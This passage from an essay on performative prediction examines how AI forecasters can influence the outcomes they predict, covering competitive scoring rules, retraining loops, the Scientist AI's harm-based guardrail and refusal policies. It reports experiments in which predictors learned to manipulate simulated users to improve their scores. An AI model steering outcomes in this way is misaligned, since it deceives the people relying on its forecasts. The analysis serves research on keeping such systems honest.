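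Other remedies change what the scorer knows. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes estimating the unpredictability from the outcomes and subtracting it, so that the score depends only on the gap. The investors' 60% would then get a perfect expected score, and 100% would get the worst in the table. But the estimate requires at least two outcomes under the same policy and the same forecast. A bank could collect these from thousands of similar loans, but a parliament that passes one licensing law would have only one outcome.

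### Making predictors compete

Another way to remove the reward for steering is to score predictors against each other. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates the problem using the example of a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of death is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The best-scoring single forecast is exactly 70%, so these patients don't get the care, much as the forecast of 19% prevented the pause. Asking one predictor for conditional forecasts doesn't help, because the predictor scores best by forecasting a 90% chance of death without extra care and an even higher chance with it. The hospital then withholds the care, and the 90% forecast is correct.

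Hudson's solution has two or more predictors forecast the result of every available action. After the decision-maker acts, each predictor receives its own score minus the average score of the others. With two predictors, A and B, this is

A's result = S(A's forecast) − S(B's forecast),

where both forecasts are for the action taken. If an honest predictor pushed the hospital towards a more predictable action, its honest rival's score would rise by the same amount, so it would gain nothing.

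With at least two predictors and a suitable rule for choosing between actions, honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning no predictor can gain by changing its forecasts while the others stay honest. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action she would prefer if she knew the true probabilities. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only rules of this zero-sum kind provide the incentive. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce honest conditional forecasts by accident.

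The experiments used small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated user favoured the actions that the forecasts rated best, and training let the predictor improve its score by changing the user's choice. Without competition, the predictor became very accurate about the actions the user took, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the benefit to the user stopped growing. With competition under the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy and the user's results kept improving. Competition also removed manipulation from networks that had already learned it. A version that compared two slightly different predictions from the same network removed manipulation faster and more completely than taking away the reward for it.

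The proofs behind these results assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. On one-off AI policy questions, real predictors would know much less, and two systems trained on similar data would share many mistakes. If both put the risk under licensing at 6% when it was really 12%, neither would lose to the other and the error would go unnoticed.

The main theorem also gives predictors a positive reason to be honest, but only in their forecasts about the action taken. A different decision rule, which always picks an action the predictors disagree about, gives them a positive reason to be honest about every action. But if the forecasts contain even a little noise, that rule picks an action at random, which no sensible government would accept.

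The named action must also be specific enough to leave little for the forecast to influence. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks which restaurant to choose without saying what she would order. A predictor could still steer her towards a cheap dish by predicting that she won't enjoy her meal. "Adopt licensing" similarly leaves open how strict the regulator will be.

In principle, the incentive works even for a one-time decision, because it depends on the expected score. A forecaster who knows in 2026 that she will be scored in 2040 has a reason to be honest. But nobody can check her forecast in 2026, and a neural network needs many scored examples to learn from. Hudson used simulated decisions to provide them. The Scientist AI couldn't be trained on scored examples from real decisions, because scoring released forecasts on outcomes they had influenced would break its rule of consequence-invariant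 training.

### Retraining on a world that earlier answers shaped

Consequence-invariant training, as Bengio and colleagues define it, still lets engineers use the outcomes of released answers as data for a later training run, so the later dataset contains the effects of earlier answers. This fits the definition of a "model feedback loop" in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, in which training or validation data depend on decisions based on a model's earlier predictions. Suppose engineers keep retraining a simple model on a question like the investors', and the question comes up often enough to learn from. The first version gives the baseline of 40%. Once people have seen that answer, the event happens half the time, so the next version gives 50%. Later versions approach 60%, as the two rival companies' predictors did.

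Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that retraining can settle on such a stable point, where another round of training leaves the model unchanged. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), the standard proofs that it will settle require the model's influence on the data to be small compared with the curvature of the training loss, which is how steeply the penalty grows as the model moves away from its best fit. The investors' reactions are weak enough to meet this condition, but the drivers' reactions on the ring road are too strong, and retraining there would alternate between 70% and 30%.

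So retraining reintroduces the influence of earlier answers, because each version is fitted to a world that the previous version's answers affected. But retraining doesn't reward a version for making the next world more predictable. This is why retraining leads to 60% in the investors' example, while training on the scores of published answers leads to 100%.

Bengio and colleagues rely on this distinction when they argue that the current run gives the predictor no reward for manipulating future data, because the dataset is fixed. Their predictor could also do better than the simple model. If the data record that the system published 40% on a certain date, a later version can treat the publication as one cause of what followed and estimate what would have happened if the system had published a different number. This estimate requires a record of which answers people saw, and it can be confounded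 because the scaffold doesn't choose at random which answers to release.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) objects that repeating a process designed for a static world can lead to complicated behaviour, and that success at performative prediction means making a population highly predictable. The second objection applies better to the best-scoring model than to a stable one, since a stable forecast of 60% is still quite uncertain. But stability isn't very reassuring in the race example, because retraining leads to 15% if the first forecast is 49% and to 85% if it is 51%. Oesterheld and colleagues think it could be safer for the answer to depend on accidents such as the starting point than for a system to select it in pursuit of a goal. That is reasonable with regard to hidden goals, but the laboratories would still end up racing.

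A more serious loophole is that people can reward consequences even if the training code doesn't. Hudson lists economic competition as one way predictors could come to exploit their influence without anyone intending it. If customers compare two companies by their scores on published timelines, the one that announces 100% beats the one that announces 60%. Something similar could happen inside a laboratory if managers kept the data preparation method that led to the best record after release. Selection across runs would then favor steering, even though each run obeyed the rule.

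Laboratories could reduce this pressure by comparing versions only on hidden answers and on questions that forecasts can't affect. Hidden answers would also help with retraining. Language models can degenerate when they train repeatedly on their own output, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* notes that fresh real data can stabilise them. New outcomes are real data, but a widely read predictor's earlier forecasts may have influenced many of them. Hidden answers can't influence the outcomes that follow them, though other forecasts still may.

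Outsiders would have trouble confirming that a company followed these rules. Bengio and colleagues concede that consequence-invariance is difficult to test or certify from a system's outputs alone. An inspector would need the training code, the datasets, and a record of which versions the company discarded and why.

### What people can test now

Engineers can already test a predictor in small artificial worlds where they have set the reaction function. They could let it observe what simulated investors do after forecasts between 20% and 60%, then ask what would happen after a forecast of 90%. Because they can rerun the simulation, they can check its answers to every interventional query and about every policy, including policies no real government would try. They can also look for steering by building a world with two equally good self-consistent answers and swapping the labels on the outcomes.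 If the predictor keeps choosing the answer that leads to the same label, something other than accuracy is affecting its choice. Passing these tests would show that a predictor can reason about its own influence, but simulated investors may react very differently from real ones.

Questions that resolve within weeks can provide hundreds of real outcomes a year. A predictor could estimate whether a committee will vote on a bill by Friday, or whether a laboratory will publish a promised safety report this month. A horizon of a few days also leaves little time for unforeseen policy changes to affect the result, an advantage some Covid-19 forecasters relied on. But it leaves equally little time for the predictor's own influence to take effect, so these questions are a weak test of its long-term influence. In the earlier timeline illustration, leaving the predictor out caused an error of 4 points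 after one year and 15 after eight.

The most informative test would withhold some of a predictor's answers at random and compare the measured effect of seeing an answer with the effect the predictor estimated. Suppose a large laboratory has 400 teams, each with a deadline for a safety evaluation. For each team, the predictor estimates the chance of meeting the deadline if the team sees its forecast and if nobody does. The laboratory then shows a randomly chosen half of the teams their forecasts and hides the other forecasts from everyone. If the predictor estimates that seeing the forecast raises the chance from 30% to 45% on average, the laboratory can compare the two groups and measure the difference with a standard error of about five percentage points. Hiding only 5% of the forecasts would roughly double the standard error, because the smaller group would have just 20 teams.

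This would check the predictor's claims about its own influence on real people, which no ordinary track record can do. But the teams would have to keep their forecasts to themselves, and an average across teams could hide that some sped up while others gave up. Executives deciding whether to race a rival might also react quite differently from a team with a deadline.

Conditional forecasts can be tested in a similar way when the options are cheap enough to try more than one. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the research project an oracle recommends and another chosen at random, then comparing the results. But a country can't both adopt a compute cap and go without one. Different countries may try different laws, but comparing the results would require knowing why each country chose its law.

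## When to refuse, restrict or rephrase the question

If nobody can properly check a predictor's answers about AI's future, its owner might prefer not to release them. An economist who thinks a bank run is likely has a similar choice, because saying so could cause one. Ortmann (2025), in *Performative Paternalism*, asks whether the economist should keep quiet or has a duty to warn the public. The predictor's owner can also answer a slightly different question, delay the answer, or give it to fewer people.

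### Reasons to refuse

The simplest reason to refuse, restrict or rephrase a question is that the answer may be wrong and the forecaster can easily excuse the error. As Ortmann points out, people can defend any bad model by claiming that it would have been right if nobody had reacted to it. Sometimes the claim is true. Many Covid-19 models predicted that cases would grow exponentially, but they often grew only linearly, and Ortmann cites research that attributes the gap largely to people changing their behaviour after reading the predictions. But a model that keeps overestimating soon looks alarmist, and the public may stop trusting the scientists behind it.

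An answer may also decide a political matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bill to license powerful AI models depends on two undecided legislators who want to end up on the winning side. The bill has a 75% chance of passing if they read a forecast of 50% or more, a 25% chance if they read a lower forecast, and a 45% chance if they read none. Forecasts of 25% and 75% are both self-consistent, so the predictor's owner could release either and be right. The choice between them would change the bill's chance of passing by 50 percentage points.

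Heitzig regards choosing among self-consistent answers as an act, which is awkward for a system that is only supposed to predict. The philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard object to such choices even when a human scientist makes them. According to Ortmann, they think using a model's influence to bring about an outcome is unjust and deceitful, because it presents the scientists' values as neutral science. Policymakers then can't weigh the costs and benefits for themselves. This objection applies to the licensing bill even if the law is a good one.

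### Reasons to answer anyway

Refusing to forecast also affects the bill. Its chance of passing is 45% if the owner stays silent, compared with 25% after one accurate forecast and 75% after the other. Ortmann makes the same point about the bank. An economist who hides her prediction to prevent a run is using her influence over events, just as she would be if she announced it. He concludes that when such a choice is unavoidable, making one must be justifiable. Silence does have the advantage of leaving the bill's chances where they were before anyone asked, but only if nobody notices the silence.

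If people do notice, they may treat it as a forecast. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that the race between laboratories has become dangerous. They know that the predictor's owner withholds its answer 80% of the time when the race is dangerous and 10% of the time when it isn't. After a refusal, they should put the chance of danger at

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 67%.

The refusal has more than tripled their estimate without giving them any reasons or details. The forecasting system's owner can avoid this by refusing whole categories of questions, whatever the answers would have been.

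If the most careful forecaster withdraws, readers will rely more on the others. Van Basshuysen notes in *Performative Power in Science* that if a researcher keeps a prediction private, others can in principle replicate it and cause the effects she hoped to avoid. For AI timelines, they wouldn't even need to replicate it, because prediction markets, startups and bloggers already publish forecasts.

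The strongest reason to answer is that governments most need forecasts on questions where the forecasts change what happens. During the pandemic, officials had to know roughly how many critical-care beds each policy would require, even though publishing the figures changed how people behaved. Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) argue in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* that this influence can make a model's predictions wrong, but that a model can also succeed by changing the course of the epidemic. If a predictor's owner refused every performative question, the predictor could answer only questions where its answers make no difference. Performativity alone is therefore a poor reason to refuse, and the owner needs to consider how a particular answer would affect events.

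### How the Scientist AI withholds an answer

The Scientist AI's guardrail does this by comparing release with silence. Bengio and colleagues have the designers name a harmful event H, such as people losing the ability to shut the system down. The scaffold then calculates

Δ = logit P(H | do(answer = q)) − logit P(H | do(no prediction)),

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds. If Δ is negative, the scaffold counts it as zero. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead of q, and this can trigger a safe fallback, such as passing the question to a person.

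A threshold of 0.69, which is ln 2, blocks any answer that at least doubles the odds of the harm. If the risk would be 1% with no answer, the scaffold blocks answers that would raise it to about 2% or more. If the risk would already be 30%, the scaffold allows answers that raise it to anything below about 46%. The same threshold therefore allows a much larger increase in percentage points when the harm is already likely. Someone who believed that an AI catastrophe was fairly likely would want a much lower α.

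Small increases can also add up. Ten answers that each raise the odds by 9% together multiply them by about 2.4, which raises a 10% risk to 21%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, on the total risk that all the released answers add compared with never answering. They suggest dividing the allowed total among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

The test also becomes more lenient when a refusal alarms people. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 10% if nobody notices a refusal, 20% if people notice it and panic, and 25% if they read the answer. A threshold of ln 2 would block the answer if the refusal would go unnoticed, because answering triples the odds of catastrophe, but would allow it if the refusal would cause panic, because answering then raises the odds by only a third.

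Designers must also decide what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult normative question and do not try to settle it. If the designers count neither the defeat nor the passage of the licensing bill as a harm, both forecasts pass the test and the guardrail does not stop the predictor from deciding the vote.

A harm test also fails to detect a misleading self-removed answer. In the earlier timeline illustration, the chance that AI research is automated within five years is 39% if the predictor is left out and 53% if it is in use. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if officials hear nothing, 9% if they read 39% and prepare a little, and 6% if they read 53% and prepare seriously. The 39% answer passes the test because it is safer than silence, and the test doesn't compare it with the 53% answer, which would have been more accurate and safer still.

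The self-consistency condition compares the released number with what would happen afterwards, which solves this only when the question is about the real world. Suppose a minister asks how likely automation would be if the predictor had never existed. The answer of 39% remains correct about that imagined world no matter who reads it, so it meets the condition. If the minister then forgets the supposition, she will expect 39% when the real chance is 53%, although the answer has passed both checks. The scaffold could prevent this by also asking the question without the supposition and showing her both figures.

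### Other ways to reply

When a forecast influences its own outcome, people commonly either welcome the influence if it does good or try to remove the error by building people's reactions into the model. Donal Khosrowi's *Managing Performative Models* (2023) finds neither response fully compelling, according to its abstract on PhilArchive. A forecasting system's owner who agrees can still change the form of the system's reply.

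The table reuses the earlier example of investors who react to a published timeline. In that example, publishing the 40% baseline raises the chance of automation to 50%, and 60% is the only self-consistent forecast. The compute cap figures are also invented.

| Form of reply | Example | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-removed figure with a warning | "40%, if nobody had seen this forecast" | A baseline free of the forecast's influence | Readers who ignore the warning expect 40% when the chance is now 50% |
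| Baseline beside the effect of release | "40% without this forecast, 60% with it" | Readers' ability to see the forecast's influence | It depends on an estimate of reactions that is hard to check |
| Range | "Between 40% and 60%" | Freedom from having to pick one number | It may be too wide to guide a decision |
| Policy-conditional forecasts | "35% with a compute cap, 65% without" | Accuracy whichever policy the government chooses | Readers don't learn which policy is likely |
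| Mechanisms and early indicators | "Watch whether AI chooses experiments as well as senior researchers do" | Outcomes that a published probability could change | Readers must estimate the probability themselves |
| Limited or delayed access | The regulator sees the forecast now, the public in a year | Decisions by people who haven't seen it | Those who see it first gain an advantage |

A warning is the easiest of these options, but it works only if people repeat the condition along with the number, and they often didn't with the pandemic forecasts.

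Publishing the effect of release beside the baseline takes some care. If the owner writes "40%, plus 10 points because you are reading this", readers will add the figures and react to 50%, which raises the chance to 55%. The forecast is correct only if the chance equals the published total after readers react to it, as it does at 60% here. The licensing bill has two such totals, so the owner would still have to choose one.

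Policy-conditional forecasts influence people more openly. Ortmann discusses an analogy from van Basshuysen and colleagues, in which a doctor warns a patient about his unhealthy habits. She can't say exactly when he will die or how he will respond, but she can tell him that healthier habits will help him live longer, and she hopes the warning will change what he does. Few people would call this manipulation, since the patient presumably wants to live longer and can see what the doctor is trying to achieve. AI policy is harder because readers want different things, but a legislator who opposes a compute cap can use "35% with a cap, 65% without" as easily as one who supports it.

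People can partly check answers about mechanisms. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to explain future events with the same causal mechanisms that explain past ones, so people can compare a claim about how AI speeds up research with existing data, even if nobody can yet check the date of full automation. The scaffold could also release the statements the Explainer considered and withhold the probability, though readers might still work out a rough number from them. Laboratories that know which indicators a regulator is watching also have a reason to make those indicators look good.

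Delaying the forecast suits questions with a fixed decision date. If the owner seals its forecast about the licensing bill until after the vote, the forecast can't influence the vote, and people can later score it as a hidden answer. But nobody can use it to decide how to vote or whether to amend the bill.

### Who should choose the answer

Everyone who might choose between 25% and 75% for the licensing bill has an interest in the result. The developer would have to obey the law, and the regulator would gain powers from it. The user who asked may be the bill's sponsor, who would prefer 75%. Letting each user choose would also affect everyone else who lives under the law.

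A rule fixed in advance is better because the people who write it don't know which bills it will apply to. They could, for instance, adopt Heitzig's even-handed variant, which includes the baseline and every self-consistent answer. For this bill it gives a range of 25% to 75%, so the two legislators can see that the result is still open. The people who write the rule still have some influence, since another rule would give a different answer, but they can't easily use that influence to help a particular side.

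Even with a fixed rule, someone still has to set the harm threshold and decide who gets access. Van Basshuysen thinks scientists should be accountable for the quality of what they publish and should avoid very harmful effects they can foresee. He wants responsibility for how much influence a result gains to be shared more widely in a democratic society. A similar division could work for a predictor. The developer would answer for its accuracy, an elected body would name the harms and set the threshold in public, and independent auditors would check that the scaffold followed the rules.

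van Basshuysen is less worried about influence itself than about influence that becomes concentrated in forecasters whose work doesn't merit it. A predictor that really was the best available might seem to deserve most of the attention. But its record on questions about AI would be very hard to check, so people could trust it far more than it deserved without finding out. Several competing predictors would help only if they were really different. He also counts groups with uniform views as a concentration of power, and predictors trained on similar data might well be such a group.

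### When only some people see the forecast

Showing a forecast to only some of the competitors in a race can make it inaccurate. In the earlier race example, a public forecast of 15% is self-consistent, while one of 60% or more leads to an 85% chance of an early release. Suppose the owner shows the 15% forecast only to the leading laboratory, and the trailing laboratory learns that the forecast exists but not its value. If the trailing laboratory assumes the forecast is high and acts as it would after a public forecast of 60%, the chance of an early release is 85%. The 15% forecast, which would have been accurate if public, is then 70 points too low. An interventional query about a race must therefore specify both the forecast and who will see it.

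A private forecast may also give one side a way to hurt the other. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises the question of which player an AI should favour when its advice gives an apparent defender enough information to sabotage an attacker. The same problem would arise if a predictor told one laboratory which of its rival's projects was most likely to fail without a certain supplier.

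The guardrail could help if its designers specified the right harm. Bengio and colleagues give as one example the concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor. The scaffold could then withhold a private forecast that would give one laboratory a decisive lead. But to identify such a forecast, it would need information about who was asking and perhaps what they had asked before. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* leaves open how much of this information, such as a user's query history or subscription tier, an AI should be allowed to use.

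LawZero's plans for access could make the imbalance worse. Fornasiere and colleagues want access to the full system to be restricted and regulated, but think a safe public version may be feasible. Its users could ask only factual questions, and none about the behaviour of agents. This is meant to prevent misuse, such as asking what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. Taken literally, though, the rule would also stop the public from asking what laboratories will do in a race or how legislators will vote, while anyone with full access might still be able to ask.

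For the race, it is probably safest to give the same forecast to all the laboratories and their regulators at the same time. The forecast would still influence the race, but its readers would be the ones the predictor assumed, and no laboratory would have to guess what its rivals had read. Showing the forecast only to a regulator could also work if she can require safety tests without revealing it. But if she suddenly inspected one laboratory, the others might guess the forecast's contents.

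### A procedure for choosing a reply

The scaffold, or the people who run it, could choose a reply in four steps.

1. Estimate how much the outcome varies with the answer. The scaffold asks the predictor for the chance of the outcome after each of several possible answers, say 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and after no answer. van Basshuysen names three things that determine a forecast's influence: how many people it reaches and who they are, whether they accept it, and how relevant it is to them. The query should describe the readers in these terms. If the results differ by only a few points, the answer's own influence hardly matters and the scaffold can skip step 3.
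2. If the question leaves something out, check that the remaining world is coherent. The question must specify what replaces the missing system, and its supposition must not contradict the training data or the question itself. If it fails, the user has to rephrase it. If it passes, the scaffold asks the same question about the real world and shows both figures when they differ.
3. Check for self-consistent answers. If there is exactly one, the scaffold can release it. If there are several, a single number would involve a choice, and if there are none, any single number would be wrong.
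4. Choose the form of reply, then apply the harm test to that reply as its actual readers will see it, including what they would infer from a refusal.

Steps 1 and 2 are separate because a forecast that nobody acts on can still be badly wrong about the real world if it leaves out the predictor's help with research. The predictor's estimates of how people would react are the weak point, because most of those reactions will never happen. When these estimates seem unreliable, giving policy-conditional forecasts or indicators is safer than claiming there is exactly one self-consistent answer.

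For the licensing bill, step 1 shows that the scaffold's answer can change the probability of the outcome by 50 percentage points. Leaving out only the answer gives a coherent baseline of 45%. Because step 3 yields two self-consistent answers, the scaffold should either give the range of 25% to 75% or seal its forecast until after the vote. A single number is enough for most bills, which are less finely balanced.

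The table applies the procedure to the four standing questions. The entries are judgements based on the mechanisms described earlier, not measurements.

| Question | How much the answer could change the outcome | Is the world coherent? | Self-consistent answers | Suggested reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Little for the next few years, more later through investment | Yes without this answer, no without any powerful AI | Probably one | The self-consistent figure beside the no-answer baseline, with early indicators for later years |
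| Race | A great deal | Yes without this answer, if rivals' predictors are also silent | Probably several | Forecasts with and without an agreement on testing, released to all laboratories and regulators together |
| Regulation | Usually little, a lot in a close vote | Yes without this answer | Usually one, perhaps two in a close vote | A single figure, or a range or sealed forecast when the vote is close |
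| Catastrophe | Possibly a great deal, in either direction | Yes without the warning, no without any powerful AI | Possibly none | The risk under each policy, with early indicators |

Outright refusal still makes sense in a few cases. If a user asks when AI research would be automated in a world without powerful AI, and won't change the question, no number would be a meaningful answer. If one laboratory privately asks whether a rival will skip its safety tests, the system's owner should refuse to answer, regardless of the forecast. The owner should announce both rules before anyone asks. A refusal then depends only on the question and who asked it, so nobody can infer the forecast from it.
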